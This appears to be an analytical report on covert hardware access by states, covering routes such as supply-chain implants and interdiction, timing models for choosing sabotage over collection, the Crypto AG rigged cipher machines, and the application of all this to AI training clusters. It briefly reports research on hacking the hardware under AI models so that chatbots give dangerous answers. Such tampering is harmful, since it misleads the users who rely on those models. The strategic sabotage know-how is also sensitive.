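# Spying or Sabotage: How States Use Secret Access to a Rival's Hardware, from Cipher Machines to AI Computing

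## Two uses of a compromised machine

Intelligence services and armed forces sometimes gain secret control over equipment that a rival depends on, such as cipher machines, network routers, factory controllers or the computers of a weapons laboratory. This control gives them an access, meaning a secret ability to read from the equipment or act on it. They can use the access for collection, copying information while the equipment keeps working as the rival expects. They can also use it for sabotage, to slow, corrupt, disable or destroy the equipment or the work that runs on it. They usually cannot do both for long, because a machine that stops working provides no more information and the rival will want to know why it failed.

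The service therefore has to keep choosing between collection and sabotage for as long as the access lasts. Collection provides a little value every day, while sabotage may be enormously valuable on one day, such as the eve of a war, and nearly worthless on any other. So the choice is largely a matter of timing, which a simple model can describe precisely.

The political scientist Michael Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, separates the two uses by purpose. Stolen information gains its value when somebody later acts on it, whereas damage is usually the objective itself. The reasons for secrecy also differ. A spy hides to keep the access, while a saboteur may need to hide until the attack but afterwards mainly conceals who was responsible, to manage escalation or avoid trouble at home.

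Often one organisation wants to spy through a compromised machine and another wants to sabotage it. A signals intelligence agency may have spent years getting into a network that a military commander wants to disable at the start of a campaign. Officials call these competing interests "equities", and the US military has a formal procedure for weighing them, the intelligence gain/loss assessment. In Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* on cyber conflict, the intelligence scholar Joshua Rovner expects the bureaucratic fights to deepen because organisations outside the intelligence agencies now have a stake in these operations. Merging the organisations may not help much. According to a review from American University, Max Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* says that integration can pool knowledge and resources, but warns that blurring the line between military work and espionage raises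 the risk of exposure.

### Routes into the hardware

Spying and sabotage both need a vulnerability, a way of reaching it, and a payload, which is the action the intruder takes once inside. The break-in is the same for both, and only the payload differs. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a public study by US experts, illustrates this with a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. The way of reaching it is a path to the cabinet, which is much harder to find if the cabinet is on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does with the papers, whether copying them (spying) or shredding or altering them (sabotage).

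Many intruders come in over the internet, but the machines a state guards most closely tend not to be connected to it, so someone has to get physically close to them. The National Academies judge that this may well be easier in the supply chain, before the equipment reaches its user.

The most ambitious approach is for an intelligence service to own the manufacturer. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in 1970, and governments around the world kept buying machines whose messages the two agencies could read. Ownership is not always necessary. According to the National Academies, a government can get a vendor, or a willing employee of the vendor, to build in a secret weakness by appealing to patriotism, using bribery or blackmail, or making the weakness a condition of export approval.

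The service can do the same thing on a smaller scale with a front company, a trading firm set up to sell one doctored product to one customer. This costs less than running a real manufacturer, but a buyer who checks the firm's background may find little history.

In interdiction, agents intercept equipment on its way to a buyer, alter it, and send it on, without involving the manufacturer. Only the chosen buyer receives altered units, but the agents must know what the buyer has ordered and who is carrying it. The National Academies list the name of the shipping company that delivers a facility's computer parts among the details an attacker may need. An insider, such as a maintenance contractor or a blackmailed operator, can instead alter the equipment on the rival's premises.

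Any of these routes can lead to an implant, which is a hidden change to the hardware or its built-in software that gives an outsider access. A rigged cipher machine may not need an added part. Its designers can weaken the mathematics instead, and an inspector who opens the case will find nothing unusual.

### How a service loses an access

To burn an access is to lose it because the rival discovers it or suspects enough to replace the equipment. The historian Michael Warner, in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence*, compares finding an implant with catching a spy. The implant may have sat in a computer for years, but once the victims find it, they typically remove it, update the system and perhaps complain through diplomats or the press. The spying state normally loses its source. Warner, writing in 2017, knew of no cyber operation that had caused a crisis to escalate into war.

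A worse outcome is that the rival finds the implant and leaves it in place. During the Second World War, British counterintelligence took control of German agents and had them keep reporting, so that German spymasters believed the network was still gathering valuable secrets. A rival can do the same with a compromised machine, and the service that planted the implant may take a long time to notice that the rival now controls its source.

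Visible damage is the most obvious way to lose secret access. In 2012 an attack that Poznansky attributes to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which nobody could have mistaken for ordinary wear. The victims of such an attack look for the way in and close it when they find it. This is one reason that, as the National Academies note, some weapons of this kind work only once or a few times.

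A service can also lose its access without anyone finding a fault in the machine, if its own government acts on intelligence that could have come from only one source. If a rival mentions a meeting place in a single encrypted message and police are waiting there, the rival will suspect the cipher. In 1927 the British government read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and Soviet diplomats moved to ciphers that Britain could not break. The British were more careful in the Second World War, when they sent aircraft to "find" Axis convoys whose routes they already knew from decrypted messages, so that the ships' crews would think the aircraft had discovered them. Collection is therefore riskier than it looks next to sabotage, because intelligence is worth little if a government never uses it, and each use gives the rival a clue.

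A service can also lose access however carefully it behaves. A defector may talk, a newspaper may obtain a document, or a technician may open a faulty unit. The rival may also unknowingly close the security hole with a routine update. A service that saves its access for a future crisis may therefore find that the access is gone when the crisis comes.

When a rival discovers a compromised machine, the service that rigged it seldom loses access to that machine alone. Controlling a supplier is attractive because it lets a service reach many units at once, so a service that has rigged a production line will usually have put the same weakness into many of them. A rival that finds the weakness in one unit knows what to look for in the rest, and if it cannot inspect them properly, it has good reason to distrust everything from the same supplier. Other customers may hear of the discovery and draw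 the same conclusion. Even a clean inspection does not restore confidence because, as Warner observes, failing to find an implant might mean that there was none, or that one looked in the wrong place.

A saboteur's whole aim can be to spread that distrust. The National Academies repeat, with an "allegedly", a story from the memoirs of the former US official Thomas Reed, in which the United States planted faulty technology for the Soviet Union to steal. Reed writes that after a catastrophic failure in a Soviet pipeline in 1982, the Soviets could not tell sound equipment from bogus: "All was suspect, which was the intended endgame for the entire operation." One memoir is thin evidence for the event, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. A discovery that could ruin a spying operation can also complete a sabotage operation.

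### Why sabotage needs collection

In practice, sabotage depends heavily on intelligence collection, beginning with the choice of target, even though the two uses seem to compete for the same scarce access. An attacker who wants to hit one particular system may need to know its processor model, operating system version, security update history, and who can enter its room. The National Academies argue that without such knowledge an attack can only be blunt. They give the hypothetical example of an attacker who shuts down a generator that powers an air defence site without knowing that it also powers a hospital.

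Collection also creates unplanned opportunities for sabotage. Rovner says the American policy of confronting adversaries inside foreign networks has this effect because it demands more ambitious collection. Poznansky classes Russia's compromise of the US software firm SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, as espionage, since there was no evidence that the intruders had degraded, manipulated or destroyed any data. But Poznansky adds that if nobody had caught them, they might have used the same access for other purposes. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, notes that most cyber operations of any type start with secret access to somebody else's system, so the target can find it difficult to tell spying from an attack or the preparations for one.

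After an attack, the saboteur needs to collect intelligence again to learn whether it worked. A corrupted computer looks the same from the outside as a healthy one, so the damage can't be photographed like a bomb crater. The National Academies warn that the smallest change in a system's setup can make it behave completely differently, so the attacker cannot simply calculate the result in advance. An intelligence service that loses its only access in the attack can no longer observe the target, so it will want a second source, such as a human agent or an intercepted telephone line, before it attacks.

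Some sabotage, however, does not expose the intruder's access. The National Academies give two examples. An intruder could alter entries in the database that schedules an army's supplies, so that units receive too much food and too little fuel. Or an internet provider controlled by a foreign intelligence service could quietly slow the transfer of large files to a defence ministry, so that targeting data arrive too late to use. In both cases, the victims see only the kind of errors and delays that occur in every large organisation. If they blame their own staff, the service can keep spying and interfering.

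Disguising sabotage as bad luck has drawbacks. Errors small enough to pass for accidents do less harm than a wrecked plant, and a long enough run of them will prompt an inquiry. Disguise also gives up some of the psychological effect. People who suspect that a database contains false entries must either work with data they do not trust or spend great effort checking everything, but the same suspicion can lead them to discover the secret access and shut it off.

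Sabotage can also help an attacker spy. Jamming a rival's secure communications may force the rival onto a less secure channel, where the attacker can listen.

Access built for spying may not work for sabotage, or the reverse. The National Academies say that the two differ technically only in the payload. Both do use the same basic components, but different payloads place different demands on the access. A service that intercepts radio messages and breaks their weak cipher can learn a great deal, but this gives it no way to change anything inside the machine that sent them. A submarine's administrative network may connect to the internet only in port, which might suit a spy who can wait for the next port call but is useless to a saboteur who must act while the vessel is at sea. A spy may still learn something from half of an intercepted document, whereas a sabotage operation that is only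 half completed may achieve nothing and still lose the attacker its access. Some means of sabotage are also useless for spying, since an explosive charge hidden in a device collects no information.

### Why AI raises the question now

Companies produce the most capable AI models in training runs, which take weeks or months of computation on clusters of thousands of linked chips. Rival governments want to know how these projects are going, and they have reason to distrust their own estimates. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model, R1, surprised senior US policymakers. DeepSeek partly credited advances in algorithms, which an observer who counts chips and data centres from outside can miss. Arnold concludes that proper observation implies some degree of espionage. In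 *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that former US officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal US technology.

Some strategists expect interference as well as spying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which bids for AI dominance will meet "preventive sabotage by rivals", a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures of this kind, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres. These are forecasts of what states would do. Whether states have the technical means is a separate question, but the hardware does look vulnerable. Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN on research which found that attackers can hack the hardware beneath major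 AI models so that chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers.

A state that planned to sabotage a rival's project only if the project came close to success would need to know how close it was. The state would therefore have to keep spying, undetected, until it decided to strike.

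## When to sabotage and when to keep listening: a model

The choice between striking now and waiting is one case of a general problem that the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). Double agents, broken codes and new weapons can all surprise an opponent, but using them usually risks revealing them. Their owner must therefore judge whether today's occasion is worth more than one that may come later.

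Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game in which each roll sets the prize on offer and waiting for a better one costs money. A player who takes every roll earns $7 on average, while one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy is to accept any roll of three or more, which earns $8.25. Axelrod showed that in games of this kind no policy beats a fixed threshold, where the player waits until the roll reaches a chosen number and then acts.

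### The Axelrod–Iliev model

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the game to secret ways into a rival's computers. They divide time into periods of, say, a year. In each period the owner of an access sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the access or save it. The model has six quantities:

- s, the stakes: what using the access would be worth in the present period. The owner knows today's stakes and how likely each level is in future, but not when any level will occur.
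- T, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the owner uses the access.
- G(T), the average gain from a use, given that the owner acts only when the stakes are at least T.
- w, the discount: the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one period later.
- S, stealth: the chance that the access still works next period if the owner uses it now.
- P, persistence: the chance that the access still works next period if the owner does not use it now.

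Let V be the value of having the access. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the stakes are high enough, and the owner gains G(T) and keeps the access with probability S. Otherwise the owner gains nothing this period and keeps the access with probability P. So

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because an owner whose access survives faces the same choice again. Solving for it gives

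V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes, and let w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An owner with a threshold of 3 acts on rolls of 3 to 6, which is four rolls out of six, and gains 4.5 on average each time it acts. The numerator is then 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, the denominator is 0.28 + 4/6 × 0.36 = 0.52, and V is 5.77. No other threshold does better. Acting on every roll gives 5.47. Waiting for a six gives only 2.94, because half the time the rival closes the access before a six comes up.

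Comparing the two choices directly gives the same answer. An owner who acts gains s, but the chance of still having the access next period drops from P to S. Acting is therefore better when s exceeds w(P − S)V, the expected loss from the extra risk. Here that loss is 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so a roll of 2 is just too low and a 3 is enough.

Low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes that come up rarely all favour waiting. When stealth is low, using the access is likely to end it. With P at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when S is 0.1, but it falls to 1 when S is 0.7, because the access will probably survive the use. When persistence is high, an owner who waits is likely to keep the access. Axelrod and Iliev work out a version in which S is always half of P. An owner with a P of 0.1 should act on any roll, since the access will probably be gone next year anyway, while an owner with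 a P of 1 should wait for a 4 or higher.

Rare large stakes make waiting more rewarding. If the six faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and nothing else changes, the best policy is to wait for the fourth face instead of the third. When stakes never vary, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, waiting gains nothing. The stakes in international politics are closer to those of the die that pays up to 32. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times, when a patient attacker would be waiting.

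In this model, espionage can itself count as a "use." Axelrod and Iliev discuss everyday Chinese cyber espionage against American companies, for example, and ask why China did not save its access for something bigger. Treating espionage as a use makes sense when a spy can either exploit a software flaw now or save it for later. It fits a rigged cipher machine less well, because the machine supplies intelligence in every period until something stops it, so the state exploiting it benefits even while it waits.

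### Adding the value of collection

The following extension is this report's own. Suppose that in every period without sabotage the access yields intelligence worth c, on the same scale as the stakes. "Use" now means sabotage only, and P is the chance that the access survives a period of collection. In a period of sabotage the owner gains s and collects nothing. Writing Pr for Pr(s ≥ T) and G for G(T), the value of the access becomes

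V = [Pr × G + (1 − Pr) × c] / [(1 − wP) + Pr × w(P − S)]

and sabotage pays when

s − c > w(P − S)V

The left side is what sabotage gains over one more period of listening, and the right side is the expected loss from exposing the access. More valuable intelligence weakens the case for sabotage because it reduces the left side and, by making the access worth more, increases the right side. The table gives V for each policy, with the same w, P and S as before. The best policy for each value of c is in bold.

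| Policy | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage at any stakes | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Sabotage at 2 or more | 5.75 | 6.03 | 6.32 | 6.61 |
| Sabotage at 3 or more | **5.77** | 6.41 | 7.05 | 7.69 |
| Sabotage at 4 or more | 5.43 | **6.52** | 7.61 | 8.70 |
| Sabotage at 5 or more | 4.58 | 6.25 | **7.92** | 9.58 |
| Sabotage only at 6 | 2.94 | 5.39 | 7.84 | 10.29 |
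| Never sabotage | 0 | 3.57 | 7.14 | **10.71** |

The best threshold rises from 3 to 4 when c is 1, and to 5 when c is 2. When c is 3, sabotage is never the better choice, even though a six is worth twice as much as a period's intelligence. Sabotage on a six gains 3 more than listening does, but it lowers the chance of keeping the access by 0.4. Because the access is worth 10.71, the expected loss after discounting is 3.86.

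More generally, sabotage can be worthwhile only if the highest possible stakes are more than (1 − wS)/(1 − wP) times c. With these numbers, that factor is about 2.3. If sabotage is certain to end the access, S is zero and the factor rises to about 3.6. If the access also has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period of listening, the factor is nearly 7.

In this model, disputes over equities can arise even when both sides reason correctly, because they value the intelligence differently. A commander who thinks it is worth 1 per period would sabotage at stakes of 4, while an agency that values it at 3 would refuse at any stakes. The gap could easily widen in a crisis, because intelligence is usually most valuable when sabotage is too. If the value of intelligence (c) rises along with the stakes (s), the eve of a war is no longer clearly the time to stop listening.

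### When persistence falls

Fear of discovery can shift the decision from listening to sabotage. Suppose c is still 3, but the owner learns that the rival's technicians have opened a faulty unit. If this cuts P from 0.8 to 0.4, equal to S, sabotage adds no further risk. The right side of the condition is then zero, so sabotage is the better choice whenever s exceeds c. An owner who would never have struck before should now strike on a 4, 5 or 6. The value of the access also falls, from 10.71 to 6.25. Israel's detonation of Hezbollah's pagers and radios in 2024 may be a case of this kind.

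Persistence can also fall for every owner at once. Axelrod and Iliev argued that the more effort people put into finding unknown software flaws, the sooner somebody else will rediscover any given one, so owners should use theirs earlier and at lower stakes. AI has since made the search much easier. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of flaws found by AI came in single or double digits through most of 2025, but one Anthropic model released in February 2026 found more than 500. By September, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was describing unprecedented numbers of patches. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicts that companies will find and fix flaws that states have kept secret for years, cutting off intelligence sources. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that AI could also shrink the supply of flaws that police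 forces' commercial hacking tools depend on, as reported by Ofonagoro (2026) in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*.

A 2026 forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raises the question of whether intelligence agencies should therefore use their stockpiles now. Its author, who disclaims expertise, also lists reasons for doubt. AI may not find the flaws that agencies prize most. High-value occasions may be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting is still better, which is Axelrod and Iliev's point about rare large stakes. The post also suggests that agencies may feel less urgency if they expect AI to find them new flaws. The model implies the opposite, because an owner who can easily replace an access loses less by burning it and should use it more readily.

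Persistence will also fall unevenly. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI to favour defenders eventually but predicts a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. A flaw may therefore remain useful for years against a neglectful target, even if it is nearly worthless against a careful one. A software update can't remove a physical implant from a circuit board. If software access is becoming shorter-lived while hardware access lasts, a state that has both has reason to use the software access first.

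### Guesses about P and S

All these results depend on numbers that nobody can measure well. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that attacks using unknown software flaws last 312 days on average. If the risk of discovery were constant, about three in ten such attacks would stay undiscovered for a year. For persistence, they cite evidence that other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which puts P close to 1. That evidence predates AI bug-hunting and concerns software that millions of people use. No comparable statistics exist for a doctored machine in one rival's laboratory.

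Small errors in these guesses can change the advice completely. When c is 2 and S is 0.4, the owner should never sabotage if P is 0.9, but should sabotage at a threshold of 4 if P is 0.7. No agency could tell those two values of P apart with confidence, and an owner who acts on the wrong one loses about a fifth of the access's value. Missing the best threshold slightly, however, loses little. In Axelrod and Iliev's own example, a threshold of 2 gives 5.75 instead of 5.77.

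The historical cases test the model only weakly, because Axelrod and Iliev infer persistence, stealth and the stakes partly from what the attackers did. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits the model as a high-stakes case with good stealth and poor persistence. China's everyday espionage also fits if China expected its access either to expire soon or to go unnoticed, but almost any early use would fit under those assumptions.

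Axelrod and Iliev call China's use of its rare-earth exports in 2010 a mistake. That year Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, halted shipments to Japan. Japan released the captain within three days, and importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used up a lasting but single-use source of pressure on a minor dispute. Yet in 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, in its trade dispute with the United States, and again had considerable leverage. Axelrod and Iliev had apparently set S too low for rare earths, even though this was the case where they were surest of its value.

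### Stakes that change over time

One of Paulson and Griffin's main objections, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, is that the model treats the stakes in each period as a new roll of a die, when a rival's weapons programme that is close to success this year will probably be close next year too. They also find the "stakes" too vague to guide a decision, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised government. Their other complaint is that the model leaves out losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm that followed reports of American spying on Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. This complaint is only partly fair, because Axelrod and Iliev say that the gain from a use should be net of such losses, though their formula can be used without estimating them.

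Paulson and Griffin replace the threshold with a date, τ, on which the owner deploys a cyberweapon. The weapon then keeps running. It brings a gain G(t) in each period while it stays hidden and a loss L(t), a negative number, in each period after the rival finds it. With E[ ] for expected values, the value of deploying at τ is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum over all later t of w^t × {E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × (1 − S^(t−τ))}

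They prove that when gains and losses are constant, or shrink at a steady rate, the owner should deploy today if doing so has positive value, and otherwise never. Any turning point of V(τ) is a minimum, so no date in between is best. Axelrod and Iliev's model also recommends immediate use when no better occasion can come along, so the two models differ less than they seem to.

To model less predictable situations, Paulson and Griffin let the gain take a random step up or down each period. They simulated 10,000 paths over ten periods, with P = 0.8, S = 0.2 and a loss of 1 per period. The best time to deploy was usually the last period with steps of 5, and usually around the first period with steps of 50. They conclude that volatile gains favour early deployment.

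There are good reasons to doubt this. The simulation picks the best date after the whole path is known, which no real owner can do. Paulson and Griffin's own rerun of the Stuxnet case points in the opposite direction, since immediate deployment was always best with steps of 1 but only about 35 per cent of the time with steps of 5. Their formula also applies P only to the gain on the day of deployment, and counts later gains and losses in full even if the rival closed the access before τ. This may be why they find that cutting P from 0.8 to 0.2 in the Chinese espionage case cannot explain early use.

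Their objection about time still holds. Axelrod partly anticipated it in 1979, noting that a fixed threshold may no longer be the best rule when the next period's situation depends on the present one. An owner who sees the stakes rising may do well to wait even after they pass T. If the stakes are about to fall sharply, because the rival is about to finish the project that sabotage was meant to delay, the owner may have to act below T. Sabotage also changes the later stakes, since a project that has lost a year is less threatening next year. Axelrod's model excludes this effect by assuming that the stakes do not depend on what the owner does.

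The model also assumes that the owner of the access knows the current stakes. But a state watching a secret project may know them only through that access, which it would lose by sabotaging the project.

### A rival who reacts

In the model, the rival either discovers the access or doesn't, and makes no choices of its own. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that S and P depend on the rival's vigilance. A sensible rival will be most vigilant when it expects trouble. If it inspects its equipment just before a war, persistence falls as the stakes rise, and an owner who has saved an access for the war may lose it before the war starts. Axelrod and Iliev, like Paulson and Griffin, leave a two-sided version to future work.

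Other researchers have modelled parts of the rival's side. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (2017) considers a defender who has found an intruder and must decide when to eject them. The defender learns more by watching, but the intruder may do damage in the meantime. While the rival watches, the owner's estimate of P looks better every month, but c may have turned negative because the rival can choose what the owner sees.

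*When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) gives the defender a timing problem much like the attacker's. Decoys and other deceptions cost money and can lose their effect, so the defender must choose when to use them, and the attacker adapts to each one. In *Spies in a barrel* (2025), a state learns about foreign agents from their earlier choices, so the agents hold back to avoid exposure. The owner of a hardware access could also hold back, collecting less in each period to keep the access longer. c and P are therefore partly the owner's choice, and an agency that takes everything it can reach may be lowering its own persistence.

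### Speed, intensity and control

In the model, the owner can also sabotage immediately and successfully once the stakes are high enough. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) argues that covert operations seldom work like this. It compares them on three qualities: speed, the time from an operation's start to its effect; intensity, which combines the severity of the effect with the number of targets; and control over both the compromised system and the results. Improving one tends to worsen the others. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants a larger effect needs wider access, which gives the victims more chances to notice. Careful control takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets.

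Maschmeyer tests the argument on five cyber operations against Ukraine, all attributed to Russian-sponsored attackers. An attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election took three months to prepare, and Ukraine undid the damage within 20 hours. A 2015 attack on the power grid took 19 months and caused less than six hours of disruption. A second attack on the grid, in 2016, took 31 months and aimed for a more severe effect, but defenders ended the disruption within 75 minutes. NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017 after about six months' work, did lasting damage on the largest scale of the five, but it spread to unintended victims. Five operations in one conflict can't establish a general law, and four of them came from the same group of hackers. But Russia had unusual advantages in Ukraine, including a shared language, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and widespread Russian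 technology in Ukrainian industry, so attackers elsewhere would probably do worse.

If Maschmeyer is right, stakes and stealth are linked. The most valuable sabotage is usually the most likely to expose the access, so S should fall as the intended damage grows. The owner also has to allow for failure. In the extension above, suppose sabotage works only half the time and is just as likely to expose the access when it fails as when it works. With c at 1, the best threshold rises from 4 to 5. With c at 2, sabotage is never worthwhile, though the owner would otherwise have struck on a 5 or 6.

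Rigged hardware may ease the constraint on speed. The attackers Maschmeyer studied spent most of their time finding a way in and learning how the target worked. An intelligence service that has already rigged the equipment can do much of that work years before a crisis. But it has to use the same access to do so, and each test of the sabotage gives the rival another chance to notice.

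## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines, 1970–2018

For almost half a century the CIA owned Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland that sold cipher machines to foreign governments. Nobody has produced evidence that the agency used the machines for anything except listening. The company's founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had grown rich in the Second World War from a portable machine that the US Army bought in large numbers. In the 1950s he agreed informally with a friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to keep the best machines away from certain countries. From 1960 the CIA paid for this under a written contract.

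By 1970 Hagelin was 77 and ready to sell. French and German codebreakers had already made an offer, and the Americans responded by joining the Germans and excluding the French. That June the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and each took half. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest public account, they hid their ownership behind a chain of intermediaries in which the Liechtenstein lawyers did not know about the BND and the German trustees did not know about the CIA. Only a few senior people at the company knew who owned it.

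Most of the story comes from a 96-page CIA history and related German papers. Journalists at the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF obtained them and published their findings in February 2020. The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services, then examined its own copy of the history and concluded in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the document was authentic, though carelessly written on Swiss details. In the history, the CIA is also celebrating an operation it ran, so its figures for success deserve some caution.

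### How the machines gave messages away

With a cipher machine of this kind, the sender and receiver agree on a secret key in advance. The machine turns the key into a long stream of seemingly random characters and mixes the stream with the message. The receiver's machine uses the same key to produce the same stream and remove it. An eavesdropper has to reconstruct the stream without the key, which should take impossibly long.

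Electronic machines produced the stream with shift registers. A shift register holds a row of ones and zeros that moves along one place at each step. The digit at the end drops out and joins the stream, and the machine fills the gap at the other end by adding digits from chosen positions. The security depends on which positions the designer chooses and how several registers are combined. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, worked out a design that looked random from outside but that the NSA could exploit. After the purchase, NSA designs reached Crypto AG through a cover company and the American electronics firm Motorola, and German ones through an advisory board supplied by Siemens.

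With one known exception, a voice encryptor, the machines did not transmit their own keys. The weakness only reduced the codebreakers' work to an amount their computers could handle, so they still had to intercept and break each message. The GPDel distinguishes these "weak" machines from the "strong" ones the company also sold. The original plan allowed NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland to have strong machines. The BND wanted to keep to that plan, but the NSA preferred to sell weak machines to nearly everyone, and by the late 1980s its targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Belgium.

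### What the owners could read

*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, counts over sixty countries as customers. Greg Miller, who reported the story for the Washington Post, put the number at more than 120 in an NPR interview, *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*. The buyers included Iran, almost all of Latin America, and most countries in the Middle East and Africa. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted Western suppliers, and the Soviets could build their own. The operation therefore revealed little directly about the United States' main adversaries.

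Crypto Museum gives these figures for the traffic that the NSA could read:

| Intercepted traffic | Share read |
|---|---|
| All enciphered messages, 1977 | 57% |
| The same, estimated without Crypto AG | 29% or less |
| Hagelin's original mechanical machines, 1980 | 82% |
| The CX-52, a stronger mechanical model, 1980 | 50% |
| Crypto AG's electronic machines, 1980 | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival | about 7% |
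| Iranian messages, 1988 | 80–90% |

The comparison with Gretag suggests how much the rigging mattered, since Gretag sold to similar governments and the agencies did not control it. The 29 per cent figure is harder to judge because nobody can know which machines Crypto AG's customers would have bought instead.

American negotiators at Camp David in 1978 knew what Egypt would concede because the NSA was reading the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo. The agency also read Iranian deliberations during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. But as Miller pointed out to NPR, this did not help President Jimmy Carter free the hostages before he left office.

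### Why the owners kept listening

Once the NSA had built a weakness into a model, every government that bought it provided more intelligence without another break-in. The owners could also design the new and replacement machines that customers ordered each year. The customers also paid for the operation. Crypto AG's turnover more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and the BND spent much of its share of the profits on other operations. The CIA history, as quoted by The Daily Beast, said foreign governments were "paying good money" to have their secrets read.

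The owners could presumably have used the machines for sabotage as well as spying. They influenced the circuits and provided the replacement chips, so they might have supplied one customer with machines that would fail on the eve of a war. But technicians would then have inspected the failed machines and might have found the rigging, which could have alerted other customers who owned the same models.

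In the timing model, this sharing makes sabotage much harder to justify. When an access had a 95 per cent chance of lasting each year and sabotage was certain to end it, sabotage was worthwhile only if the stakes were more than about seven times the value of a year's intelligence. Suppose a hundred customers each supply intelligence worth 1 a year. If each customer's machines had a separate weakness, the threshold for sabotaging one customer would still be about 7. If all hundred shared one weakness, the threshold would rise to about 590, because the owner would also lose the intelligence from the other ninety-nine.

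That calculation was too pessimistic, because customers repeatedly found weaknesses without exposing the whole operation. Italy and Egypt complained about one model in 1976, and Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted an improved design that the NSA could still break with more computing power. In 1979 the Argentine navy found a flaw in the company's newest series and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires. Wagner offered a replacement that the NSA had already prepared. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines also wanted a promise that the company would not tell their neighbours, whose messages they hoped to read themselves. A customer who finds a flaw may therefore have a reason to keep it quiet. And because customers usually ask the manufacturer for the repair, a spy who owns the manufacturer can use the discovery to make another sale.

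The company's own engineers were harder to manage. After the Syrian army found a weakness in its voice encryptors, Peter Frutiger, the head of research, gave it a secure design, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. Wagner dismissed Frutiger in 1977 against the advice of the NSA, which feared what an angry former employee might do. The GPDel found that the company's former research chief went to the Swiss federal police the same year and correctly told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it weaken machines for export.

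The Swiss army's signals office took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the manual. If a technically capable state could not settle the matter with an insider's accusation and a machine to take apart, a customer with less expertise had little chance.

### Libya's messages and Iran's suspicions

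In April 1986 a bomb exploded at La Belle, a discotheque in West Berlin. President Ronald Reagan blamed Libya and ordered air strikes against it. In a televised address, he said that Libya had sent its embassy in East Berlin orders for an attack and that the embassy had reported success afterwards. He called the evidence direct, precise and irrefutable. Anyone in Tripoli who had handled those messages could guess that the Americans had read them. Der Spiegel (1996) later drew the same inference and named Libya, Iran and Iraq among Crypto AG's customers.

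Any government that wants to justify a military attack faces Reagan's problem. It needs persuasive evidence, and the more convincing the evidence is, the more it reveals about how the government obtained it. During the Second World War, Britain sent aircraft to "find" convoys so that the enemy would have a false explanation for its losses. Reagan's address gave Libya very little reason to doubt that the United States was reading its messages.

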